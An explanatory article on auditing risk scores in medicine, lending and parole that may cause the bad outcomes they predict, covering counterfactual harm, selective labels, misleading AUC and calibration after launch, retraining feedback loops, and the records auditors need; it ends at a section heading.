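# Auditing risk scores that may cause the bad outcomes they predict

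## How a risk score can cause the outcome it predicts

A risk score is a number from a statistical or AI model that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, usually a bad one such as death, default on a loan or a new offence. Hospitals, lenders, parole boards and public services use risk scores to decide who gets something scarce or burdensome, such as life support, credit, release or a place on a job scheme. We call whatever they give or withhold "the help", and the rule or habit that ties it to the score "the gate". A score is self-fulfilling when people's acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely.

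*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional intensive care patient, Hans, who has a sudden cardiac arrest at 62. He is resuscitated, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Over the next few days, prognostic tests point to severe damage, and his physicians expect that if he wakes at all, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness. After talking with his family, they stop life support (withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy, or WLST), and Hans dies. Studies of coma count death as a poor outcome, so his case is recorded as a poor prognosis followed by a poor outcome, even if he would have recovered with continued life support.

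### The two links

A score causes the outcome it predicts only if it changes who gets help and that help changes the outcome. If Hans's family would have asked the physicians to stop treatment whatever the tests showed, the prognosis made no difference. If he would have died on the ventilator anyway, the prognosis changed only when and how he died. An auditor needs separate evidence on each of the two effects.

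King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, divide the same chain into four elements. Someone treats the prediction as credible, someone uses it, the situation it concerns is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about for that reason. Their standard illustration is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran in an American elementary school in the 1960s. The researchers picked about 20 percent of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had marked these children out for rapid intellectual growth. Eight months later those pupils had gained more in IQ than the rest. Since chance had picked the names, the prediction carried no information about the children, and any real difference had to come from what teachers did with it. (Later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of the effect.)

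The link from help to outcome needs the idea of a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person under the decision that nobody took. Write Y(help) for a person's outcome with the help and Y(no help) for the outcome without it. Records can hold only one of the two. For Hans they hold Y(no help), which is death, and Y(help) will stay unknown. In a group of similar people, the share who would do badly with help is the *risk under help*, and the share who would do badly without it is the risk without help. The damage a gate does to the group is then a product:

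rise in risk = (fall in the chance of getting help that the score causes) × (risk without help − risk under help)

Each factor stands for one link, and if either is zero there is no rise. The formula assumes that the people who lose help would have gained about as much from it as others in their group.

King and Mertens distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction. If Hans would have recovered on continued treatment, the prediction was transformative, because it changed his outcome. If he would have done badly anyway, it was operative, because it brought about an outcome that would have happened without it. Only transformative predictions add to the number of people harmed, and when life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, the patient's file almost never shows which kind the prediction was.

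### A running example

In this invented example, a hospital has 2,000 patients who could receive a treatment. Half have a poor outlook and half have a good one.

| Group | Risk under help | Risk without help | Bad outcomes if everyone gets help | Bad outcomes if the hospital refuses the poor-outlook group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a poor outlook | 40% | 70% | 400 | 700 |
| 1,000 with a good outlook | 20% | 30% | 200 | 200 |
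| All 2,000 | | | 600 | 900 |

Until now the hospital has treated everyone. A model built on its records gives the two groups scores of 40% and 20%, and both are correct estimates of risk with treatment. The hospital then starts refusing treatment to anyone scored above 30%. The poor-outlook group loses treatment, and 300 more people are harmed.

After the change, 700 of the 1,000 refused patients do badly, which is consistent with their poor scores. If the treatment never hurts anyone, 400 of them would have done badly even with it and the other 300 would not have, but no one can tell from a patient's file which group that patient belongs to. The gap in the rate of bad outcomes between refused and treated patients has grown from 20 points to 50, so the score now seems to separate the two groups better than before launch.

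The patients with the worst outlook also had the most to gain from the help, 30 percentage points against 10 for the others. If the hospital had only 1,000 places, giving them all to the poor-outlook group would lead to 100 extra bad outcomes among the other patients, while giving them all to the other patients would lead to 300 extra in the poor-outlook group. A risk score ranks people by how badly they are likely to do, not by how much the help would benefit them.

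### Which way the gate points

The hospital's rule favours people with good prospects. Rules like this are common where help is scarce or hard on the patient, and they can make a pessimistic prediction come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that decides who may have ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, with a rule that excludes anyone whose predicted survival is under 10%. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre denies them the treatment, even though such tumours respond better to radiation. It ends up treating the patients who benefit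 least. Banks likewise refuse loans to risky applicants or, less severely, grant the loan at a higher interest rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that the higher rate makes default more likely.

Other gates favour people in greatest need. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack. School districts in the United States use early-warning systems to find pupils who may not graduate and direct resources to them. Kim and Perdomo (2022) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that if the help works, the pupils graduate and the original predictions look wrong. The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the hospital at first treats nobody, so the model gives scores of 70% and 30%, and then starts treating everyone scored above 50%. Bad outcomes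 in the poor-outlook group fall from 700 to 400, and the score appears to overstate their risk by 30 percentage points. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success and warn that clinicians may lose trust in it and stop using it.

An auditor therefore has to establish the direction of the gate early. But a gate that favours need can still produce a self-fulfilling score if the help harms the people who receive it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this is less likely in medicine, where most treatments have been shown to help on average before doctors use them, but a treatment that helps on average can still harm a subgroup.

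Their paper also uses the term "self-fulfilling" differently, for a model whose AUC stays level or rises after launch. AUC measures how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking. This definition of "self-fulfilling" depends only on the observed data, not on whether the model causes harm, and the model did good in half of the self-fulfilling cases the paper tabulates.

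### Refusal that causes the outcome and refusal that hides it

When a lender turns down an applicant who scores badly, the applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's records show neither a default nor a repayment. The refusal hides whether the applicant would have repaid, but it does not cause a default. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcome data exist only for people who received one particular decision. The same problem arises in bail decisions, because a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up if released.

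Hidden outcomes can badly mislead a model even when its decisions don't change anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In lending terms, everyone in the population would repay, and 90 percent of people are of one type and 10 percent of another. The model has a single weight, which cannot be negative, and any positive weight makes the lender accept only the smaller group. With data on everyone, the best weight is zero and the lender accepts everyone. With data on accepted applicants alone, the best weight appears to be the largest one allowed, so retraining moves the model as far as possible from the correct weight. The lender then keeps rejecting 90 percent of the population, even though nobody has ever defaulted.

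Refusing a loan can cause the predicted outcome or hide it, often depending on which outcome the score predicts. If the score predicts default on the loan, refused applicants have no outcome to observe, and an auditor who counts them as defaults invents evidence for the score. If it predicts insolvency within two years, the outcome can be observed for every applicant, but refusal can change it. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a business that would have stayed afloat with the loan and goes bankrupt without it. An auditor who ignores the refusal's role in such a bankruptcy credits the score with predictive accuracy it may not have had.

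WLST both causes a death and hides whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore handles coma prognosis as a selective-labels problem, in which treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. A database that records the outcome only as "died" doesn't show the role of the treatment decision.

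A score can also affect how people measure the outcome. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed and so marks the exam generously, although the pupil has worked no differently. The same can happen whenever the person who records the outcome has seen the score.

### Newly caused and inherited self-fulfilment

In the running example, the hospital treated everyone until it launched the score, and this change caused 300 more people to have bad outcomes. Comparing the years before and after the launch would show the increase.

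Now suppose the hospital had, out of habit, refused to treat the poor-outlook group for years before anyone built a model. The training records would show 70% of that group doing badly, and the model would predict a 70% risk. Because the refusals would simply continue after the score was launched, a before-and-after comparison would find no effect, although 300 in every 1,000 such patients would still come to harm for lack of treatment. This is inherited self-fulfilment, in which the model's prediction includes the harm caused by past refusals as if it were natural risk. The effect can also be partial. If the hospital had refused a random half of the group, the records would show 55% doing badly. Both figures should be compared with the 40% risk under treatment, but the records may contain little or no data for estimating it.

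Retraining the model turns new self-fulfilment into the inherited kind. In the ECMO example, the model first predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. This is just below the cut-off, so they get no ECMO and die. The next version of the model, fitted to those deaths, predicts 0% survival. If ECMO technology improved in the meantime and could now help such patients, nobody would find out.

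Errors can also pass from one test to another, even in a blinded study. Mertens and colleagues describe researchers who evaluate a new brain-monitoring method for coma patients and keep the treating doctors blind to its results. The doctors still use an older test of the brain's response to nerve stimulation, and withdraw life support when the result is positive. The older test has an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7%. Patients with false-positive results die, the study records poor outcomes, and the researchers calibrate the new method to those outcomes, which include the older test's errors.

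Machine-learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters can account for a forecast's own effect. If the outcome is a continuous function R of the prediction, and both lie between 0 and 1, then some prediction y satisfies y = R(y) and so comes true even after it is published.

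However, a forecast coming true is only weak evidence that it is a good one to use. If the hospital moves its cut-off to 50%, a forecast that 40% of the poor-outlook group will do badly leads the hospital to treat them, and 40% do badly. A forecast of 70% leads it to refuse them treatment, and 70% do badly. Both forecasts are correct, but 300 more people do badly under the second.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining converges to such a model if the error measure is strongly convex (constant γ) and smooth (constant β), and the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, with ε smaller than γ/β. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Hardt and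 Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they generate never contradict them. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions feed back into the data, and showed that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

One way to keep a risk score from influencing the outcome it predicts is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible decision, such as 40% with treatment and 70% without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that this removes the influence if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the decision. If nurses also check less often on patients with poor scores, part of the influence remains.

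### What is wrong with a prediction that makes itself true

Most complaints about self-fulfilling scores concern the harm they do. King and Mertens identify other problems, starting with what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as fixed when one's own actions influence it. A credit agency makes this mistake if it regards "being a bad risk" as a fact about the customer when its own rating raises the customer's borrowing costs. The mistake also blurs responsibility, because the people who built the score can say they only made a prediction and those who used it can say they only relied on one.

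They also argue that nothing signals to users that these forecasts are wrong. They imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots from software that, because of a bug, produces essentially random output. One captain sends extra officers to each predicted hotspot, and the extra officers record more crime there. The other rotates which officers patrol the hotspots but keeps the number of officers the same. At the end of the month, the second captain sees that the forecasts were worthless, while the first sees that they largely came true and trusts them more. Both captains used the same software, so whether a score is self-fulfilling depends on how people act on it as much as on the model.

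An organisation can therefore check its predictions against outcomes carefully and still learn nothing about its mistakes. King and Mertens describe two loops that can result. In a credibility loop, users rely more heavily on the score because it seems to have done well. In an outcome loop, the outcomes that the score helped to cause become part of the data for the next model.

The argument is philosophical and its main examples are invented. It shows that a score can have a good track record because it causes the outcomes it predicts, so anyone who cites such a record as evidence must show that this hasn't happened. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the effect is in a given hospital or bank. King and Mertens accept that a controlled study could reveal the problem if nobody used the predictions in the comparison group, but they doubt that organisations under practical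 pressure will often run one.

### When self-fulfilment may be acceptable

King and Mertens also describe a self-fulfilling prediction that involves no process mistake. Everyone at the bedside of a comatose patient may understand that a poor prognosis will lead to withdrawal of life support, and that withdrawal will lead to death. They go ahead because the patient would not have wanted to survive in the condition the doctors expect. Mertens and colleagues think such a decision can be very reasonable, even though some patients who would have recovered will die. They consider it morally objectionable when the people deciding don't acknowledge that they made an uncertain outcome certain.

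An auditor should distinguish two ways a patient's wishes can affect the decision. Some patients have refused life support in advance, whatever the prognosis. The score then plays no part in the decision, so the first link is missing. Under the protocol of a current cardiac-arrest trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an advance directive can justify early withdrawal, but a presumed poor outcome cannot do so before the formal assessment at 72 hours or later. Other patients would accept treatment only if they had a fair chance of recovery. For them, both links hold, and a good decision requires an accurate estimate of their risk with treatment.

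It also depends on someone knowing what the patient wanted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases.

Scarcity could also justify refusing treatment. If there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone, some patients have to be refused, and some of them will do badly as a result. On a simple count of people harmed, the hospital in the running example could defend refusing its 1,000 poor-outlook patients only if giving their treatment to others prevented more than 300 bad outcomes. The hospital must present this openly as an argument about rationing. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the real reason for withholding it is cost.

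Even when doctors have good reason to withdraw treatment, the patient's death afterward does not show whether the prognosis was right. Mertens and colleagues conclude that researchers should hesitate to state a precise false-positive rate for any test that has led doctors to withdraw treatment.

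## Why good accuracy after launch does not clear a score

Developers usually support a medical risk score with a validation study, which compares its predictions with what happened to past patients. After launch, the hospital may repeat the comparison on new patients, and the monitoring that medical regulators ask for also focuses on this comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a score can pass both checks even when using it makes patients worse off.

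AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the bad outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. For a score with only two values, AUC equals the average of sensitivity (the share of people with the bad outcome who had the poor score) and specificity (the share of people without it who had the good score).

While the hospital treated everyone, 400 of the 600 people with bad outcomes had the poor score (67%), and 800 of the 1,400 others had the good score (57%), so the AUC was 0.62. After the hospital stopped treating the poor-outlook group, 700 of the 900 people with bad outcomes had the poor score (78%), and 800 of the 1,100 others had the good score (73%). The AUC rose to 0.75, although the model and the mix of patients were the same. The score ranked people better only because refusing treatment had led to bad outcomes for 300 more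 people in the poor-outlook group.

### When a harmful launch leaves the AUC intact

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this pattern does not depend on particular numbers. Their set-up has one feature with two values, such as fast or slow tumour growth, one treatment that a patient either gets or does not, and one yes-or-no outcome. Before launch, doctors ignored the feature and treated everyone or no one. After launch, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. Treatment therefore goes to patients with good prospects if the outcome is good, such as surviving a year, and to patients in greatest need if it is bad, such as a heart attack. The mix of patients stays the same throughout.

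They define a score as harmful if some group does worse under the new rule than under the old one. The old rule treated both groups alike and the new rule separates them, so the launch changes treatment for exactly one group. If that group does worse, the average outcome is therefore worse too.

Suppose treatment goes only to patients with good prospects and never makes anyone worse off. The AUC then cannot fall after launch, whether the launch helped or harmed patients. If everyone was treated before, patients with poor prospects lose treatment and do worse. If no one was treated before, patients with good prospects gain treatment and do better. Either change widens the gap between the groups. The proof does not depend on how accurate the score was before launch, so a high AUC in historical data, even data from other hospitals, does not guarantee that the new rule will help patients.

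The hypothetical cancer centre that rations radiotherapy is a case of this kind. It starts by treating everyone, and its model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The centre then withholds radiotherapy from patients with short predicted survival, to spare them side effects it assumes are worth bearing only for those with longer to live. In a formal version by van Amsterdam and colleagues, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the patients who still receive it get only side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours already had shorter survival, and losing radiotherapy shortens it further, which raises the AUC. Some real scores have the same purpose. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is partly meant to stop doctors overtreating patients with a poor outlook, for whom they expect treatment to be futile.

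To find out how large the effect could be, the researchers calculated the AUC before and after launch for about 4,600 combinations of assumptions. They varied how common the feature was, how strongly it predicted the outcome, how well the treatment worked, and how much its effect differed between the groups, with odds ratios no more extreme than 2.5. Some launches caused harm while the AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. This happened at ordinary effect sizes, even when the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other, and also when the researchers kept only treatments that help on average. The calculations use no patient data, so they cannot show how often this happens in practice.

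### Reading a change in AUC

The researchers also apply the argument in reverse. If an auditor knows whether the gate gives help to people with high or low scores, and whether everyone or no one got that help before the launch, the change in AUC indicates whether the launch did good or harm. The table below rearranges their version and adds figures for the running example.

| Who gets help after launch | Who got it before | If AUC rises, the launch was | If AUC falls, the launch was | Running example |
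|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with good prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial | AUC 0.62 → 0.75, 300 more bad outcomes |
| People with good prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful | AUC 0.70 → 0.75, 100 fewer |
| People in greatest need | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful | AUC 0.62 → 0.55, 100 more |
| People in greatest need | No one | Harmful | Beneficial | AUC 0.70 → 0.55, 300 fewer |

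The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move together. When it changes, the auditor has to work out which group's outcomes changed. A hospital that treats only the good-outlook group has an AUC of 0.75 whatever it did before. Switching to this policy caused 300 bad outcomes if the hospital used to treat everyone, but prevented 100 if it used to treat no one.

In the table's last row, the score loses accuracy because the treatment works. It lowers the poor-outlook group's risk to 40%, close to the untreated group's 30%. If it cut the risk to 20%, the AUC would be 0.43, worse than chance, although 500 fewer people would come to harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such cases "beneficial self-defeating".

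Doctors' responses to alerts may affect how to interpret a well-known evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score in hundreds of US hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the evaluation found an AUC of 0.63 at a large academic centre. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. If doctors acted on the alerts and prevented sepsis, most of the remaining cases would be in patients without an alert, which would lower both the AUC and the share of cases caught. If doctors did little in response, the model predicted badly. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, so an auditor would have to find out what doctors did after an alert.

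Van Amsterdam and colleagues want new scores to be evaluated in randomised trials. They offer the table only for checking scores already launched without a proper evaluation.

### Calibration gives a warning, until someone retrains the model

Calibration compares predicted with observed rates, and in the running example it does show a problem. The score predicted that 40% of the poor-outlook group would do badly, but after launch 70% do. In the good-outlook group, whose treatment did not change, the predicted and observed rates are both still 20%.

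If nothing else has changed, the 30-point gap is the rise in risk that the launch caused. It leaves out any harm from earlier refusals. If the hospital had already been refusing a random half of the poor-outlook group, the gap after launch would be only 15 points, between a predicted 55% and an observed 70%. That gap corresponds to 150 extra bad outcomes, although refusing the whole group causes 300.

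A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model predicts 70% for the poor-outlook group. Calibration is perfect again, the AUC is still 0.75, and the hospital still refuses the group because 70% is above its 30% cut-off. Retraining has changed nothing for the patients, but it has removed the calibration error that was a warning of the problem.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a second theorem about calibration, for a score that was calibrated before launch and a new rule that treats the two groups differently. The score stays calibrated after launch if and only if, in each group, either treatment did not change or treatment has no effect on the outcome. To stay calibrated, the score must match both a group's old outcome rate and its new one, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is the change in the chance of treatment multiplied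 by the treatment's effect, which is zero only if one of those two is zero. The researchers conclude that a score calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions, because launching it did not change the outcome rate in either group.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) restates an earlier proof that decisions based on calibrated predictions are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This does not contradict the result above, because the proof weighs correct against mistaken decisions while taking people's outcomes as given, so it does not cover outcomes that the decisions themselves cause.

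The theorem can miss self-fulfilment inherited from the old rule, because it only compares the new rule with the old one, which may itself have been bad. If the hospital had always refused the poor-outlook group, the score would be calibrated both before and after launch. The launch would also not be harmful by the paper's definition, because no group would do worse than before, even though the 300 bad outcomes would still be avoidable.

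| | Everyone treated, before launch | After launch | After retraining | Poor-outlook group refused all along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, poor-outlook group | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Observed rate, poor-outlook group | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Recorded false-positive rate | 43% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Bad outcomes that treating everyone would prevent | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

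An auditor who arrives after the retraining sees the same figures they would see at a hospital that has refused these patients for decades. Only older records can show that the hospital once treated these patients and that 40% of them did badly.

### What research on retraining has found

In 2020 the usual advice was to keep models up to date, and two groups showed how this could go wrong. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care, using 31,269 samples from a Boston hospital. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death, doctors who trusted it would switch the patient to palliative care and the patient would die. They therefore changed that patient's recorded outcome from survival to death and retrained the model on the altered records. After each update they reset the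 cut-off so that the model would wrongly predict death for 20% of the survivors in the accumulated records, a false-positive rate of 20%.

On a separate set of patients with unaltered records, the false-positive rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed level. Retraining had raised the model's predicted risks of death overall but left the order of patients much the same, and the AUC depends only on that order. In a version that followed the hospital's records from 1998 to 2019, a model retrained each year on clean data did better than one last updated in 1997. When the retraining used the altered data, the model without updates did better.

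Adam and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Refitting on the most recent year alone, which earlier work had recommended for clean data, was among the worst methods. The best remedy they tried was to leave out every new patient predicted to die, which worked almost as well as the ideal of removing only the altered records. They call their study a worst-case analysis. Its central assumption is that when doctors always follow the model, every patient wrongly predicted to die does die. They recommend the false-positive rate over AUC for detecting the problem, but a hospital cannot calculate the rate they used, because when a patient dies after a wrong prediction of death, the prediction is recorded as correct. This is why the recorded false-positive rate in the running example falls from 43% to 27%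 as the harm occurs.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) studies gates that give more help to people with higher scores. If a team fits a replacement score while people are still acting on the old one, the data include the old score's effects, so the new score is miscalibrated once the old one is removed. With repeated updates, the scores can swing back and forth. This happens in the version of the running example where the hospital treats everyone scored above 50%. Once the poor-outlook group gets treatment, the next model scores it at 40%, so the hospital stops treating it. The group's risk then returns to 70%, the following model scores it above 50%, and the hospital treats it again. The number of bad outcomes alternates between 700 and 1,000.

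A swing like this is at least visible. When the gate favours good prospects, the retrained model's predictions agree with the refusals and everything looks stable, so the mistake is much harder to notice.

Developers of public services have faced the problem of replacing a score already in use. Scotland's health service gives general practitioners a score called SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that while researchers were building the fourth version, doctors could already see the third and might act on it.

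*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also examines the danger that updates amplify a model's errors. OR Manager (2023) summarises a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate retraining a model, building a new model after another was in use, and running two models at once. Retraining could make performance worse, and one model's effects on care could spoil the data for another. An audit of one score may therefore have to cover other scores that affect the same patients.

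Measurements from a working hospital are scarcer. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that has warned of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. Clinicians already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient, and judged a rate of 10% closest to what they had observed. AUC fell by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up over time. This is fairly reassuring about a single update. But CHARTwatch prompts doctors to give more care, so we can learn little from the study about scores that lead to refusal, where a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts.

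Some newer methods are designed to recalibrate a model while allowing for its effects. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for a step-by-step version and tests it on predictions of credit default. A guarantee that predictions remain reliable under the lender's own decisions is useful to the lender, but it does not show that refused applicants would have done as badly with a loan. The retrained score in the running example is reliable in the same limited sense.

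### What survives when the assumptions fail

Real scores use many features and take many values, and doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before a score was launched. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. The table for reading AUC does not apply even to three groups.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone and has 200 patients scored at 20%, 1,000 scored at 40% and 1,000 scored at 80%. It then stops treating anyone scored above 30%. Treatment makes no difference to the patients scored at 80%, but without it the risk of those scored at 40% doubles to 80%. The launch causes 400 extra bad outcomes, and the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.63 because the two refused groups now have the same risk and the score no longer separates them. The table would wrongly class this launch as beneficial, because it treats any fall in AUC under this kind of gate as a sign of benefit. A calibration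 check would still reveal the problem, since the score predicted 40% for a group in which 80% now do badly.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, give a more general account of how help changes the AUC, for any kind of feature. They consider help that goes to people at random, as in a trial. Let μ₀ be the overall rate of bad outcomes without help and μ₁ the rate with it. Their formula can be rearranged as

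AUC with help − 0.5 = [μ₀(1 − μ₀) × (AUC without help − 0.5) + σ] / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)]

where σ is the covariance between a person's percentile on the score and the change in risk that the help brings about. If the help does most for people with high scores, σ is negative and pulls the AUC down. In the running example μ₀ is 0.5, μ₁ is 0.3 and σ is −0.025, which gives an AUC of 0.62 with everyone treated against 0.70 with no one treated.

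AUC therefore depends on who got help, even when the score played no part in deciding who got it. Chen and colleagues show that this can mislead an organisation choosing between two scores. If the organisation tests them on people who received help, the comparison is biased towards the score that gives high values to people who benefit least from the help. The organisation may then pick the score that is worse at predicting risk without help.

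The calibration theorem also supports a weaker conclusion when different kinds of people share a score. Suppose 1,000 patients are scored at a 40% risk of a bad outcome with treatment. Treatment helps half of them, whose risk without it is 50%, and harms the other half, whose risk without it is 30%. If the hospital treats none of them, 400 still have bad outcomes and the score remains calibrated, although there are 50 more bad outcomes in the first half and 50 fewer in the second.

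A weaker version of the theorem holds for any number of features and any past policy. If a score is calibrated before and after launch, and the mix of scores stays the same, then the average rate of bad outcomes at each score has not changed, and neither has the total. The launch may still have moved harm from some people to others with the same score, and it may have continued an old harm.

### Warning signs in routine metrics

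The most useful sign of new harm is that bad outcomes rise above the predicted rate among people who lost help, while predictions stay accurate for people whose help did not change. To see it, an organisation has to keep scoring new cases with the original model, even if decisions now rely on an updated version. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested an alarm of this kind on a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked, but a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated.

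The pandemic alarm also shows that this sign is limited, because calibration can fail for reasons unrelated to the score, such as sicker patients or changes in how staff record outcomes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls for more research on how to tell such shifts apart from a model's own effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method designed to identify whether a model caused a change in a stream of data. Small effects are hard to detect even without such shifts. Among 1,000 refused people with a predicted risk of 40%, the observed rate can vary by about 3 percentage points either way through chance alone, so 30 extra bad outcomes could easily pass unnoticed.

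Adam and colleagues suggest testing for a rise in sensitivity after launch. In the running example, sensitivity rises from 67% to 78% when the hospital withdraws treatment from the poor-outlook group. But it also rises, from 70% to 78%, if a hospital that used to treat no one starts treating the good-outlook group, which prevents 100 bad outcomes. A rise in sensitivity or AUC alone doesn't show whether the score caused harm or benefit, but it is a reason to look up what the organisation did before launch.

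Auditors can also run successive versions of a model on the same old cases. If the predicted risk for one kind of patient jumps from 40% to 70% between versions, and the organisation was refusing those patients in the meantime, the newer model may have been trained on bad outcomes that the refusals caused. The jump could also reflect a real change in the disease or the economy. When a score is used to give help to the people at highest risk, observed rates well below the predictions may mean that the help is working, or that the model overestimated the risk from the start.

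Steady accuracy is the hardest result to interpret. It could mean that nobody acts on the score, that the help makes no difference, or that people were already being refused help long before the model. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that once a model can change outcomes, the people monitoring it must define what they measure in causal terms, which also determines what data they need. AUC and calibration require only scores and outcomes, so an organisation can report both for years without recording who got help. Counting how many people received help at each score, before and after launch, would at least show whether there was any change in treatment that the score could have caused.

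## Checking whether the score changes who gets help

A score's effect on decisions is the difference between the share of people who get help when staff use it and the share who would get help without it. Organisations more often report how many decisions agree with the score, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a score marks 100 patients for refusal and doctors refuse 90 of them. The doctors agreed with the score in 90% of these cases, but if they would have refused 80 of the patients anyway, the score added only 10 refusals.

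Counting overrides is also misleading when the score takes effect before the formal decision. In Louisiana, a poor score stops a prisoner from getting a parole hearing, so the parole board never gets the chance to override it.

### Records to obtain

| Record | What the auditor needs from it |
|---|---|
| Model versions and cut-offs | Start and end dates, and a working copy of each version that can score old cases |
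| Score log | Every score, who saw it, and whether they saw it before or after making up their minds |
| Decisions | Who decided what, and when, including cases from a year or two before launch |
| Overrides | Departures from the score in both directions, the reasons, and requests to depart that a manager turned down |
| People who never reached a decision | Cancelled hearings, withdrawn applications, people whom staff told not to apply |
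| Supply of help | Places, beds, money and staff available each week |
| What refused people received | Substitute help, help from elsewhere, successful appeals and later refusals |
| Instructions and incentives | Training material, performance targets, discipline for departing from the score |
| Other changes | New laws, budgets, managers or scores that arrived around the same time |

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need nursing care after hospital, shows why the records should start before launch. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, objected to producing documents from before July 2019, when it first used the tool for its own members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the objection in its *Order* (2026) because any change in the company's practices when it adopted the tool was relevant to the case. The court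 ordered the company to produce policies and training material from January 2017 onwards, along with documents on the tool's design goals, the evaluation and discipline of the staff who coordinate care, and the work of an internal AI review board. The company did not have to produce the source code or the data and rules behind the tool. At this stage, an auditor needs the scores that staff saw and the decisions they then made, but not the source code.

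Records should also follow people after a refusal, because a count of successful appeals can include patients who later lost their cover anyway. In July 2026 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, asked UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, how many patients had appealed against a notice ending their cover and how many had won. They also asked how many of the winners then received another notice, and how soon. In a 2023 series for the news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman describe the case of Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. His wife won two appeals to keep him in a nursing facility, but a third denial came a few days after the second win, and that one stood.

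### Comparing decisions before and after launch

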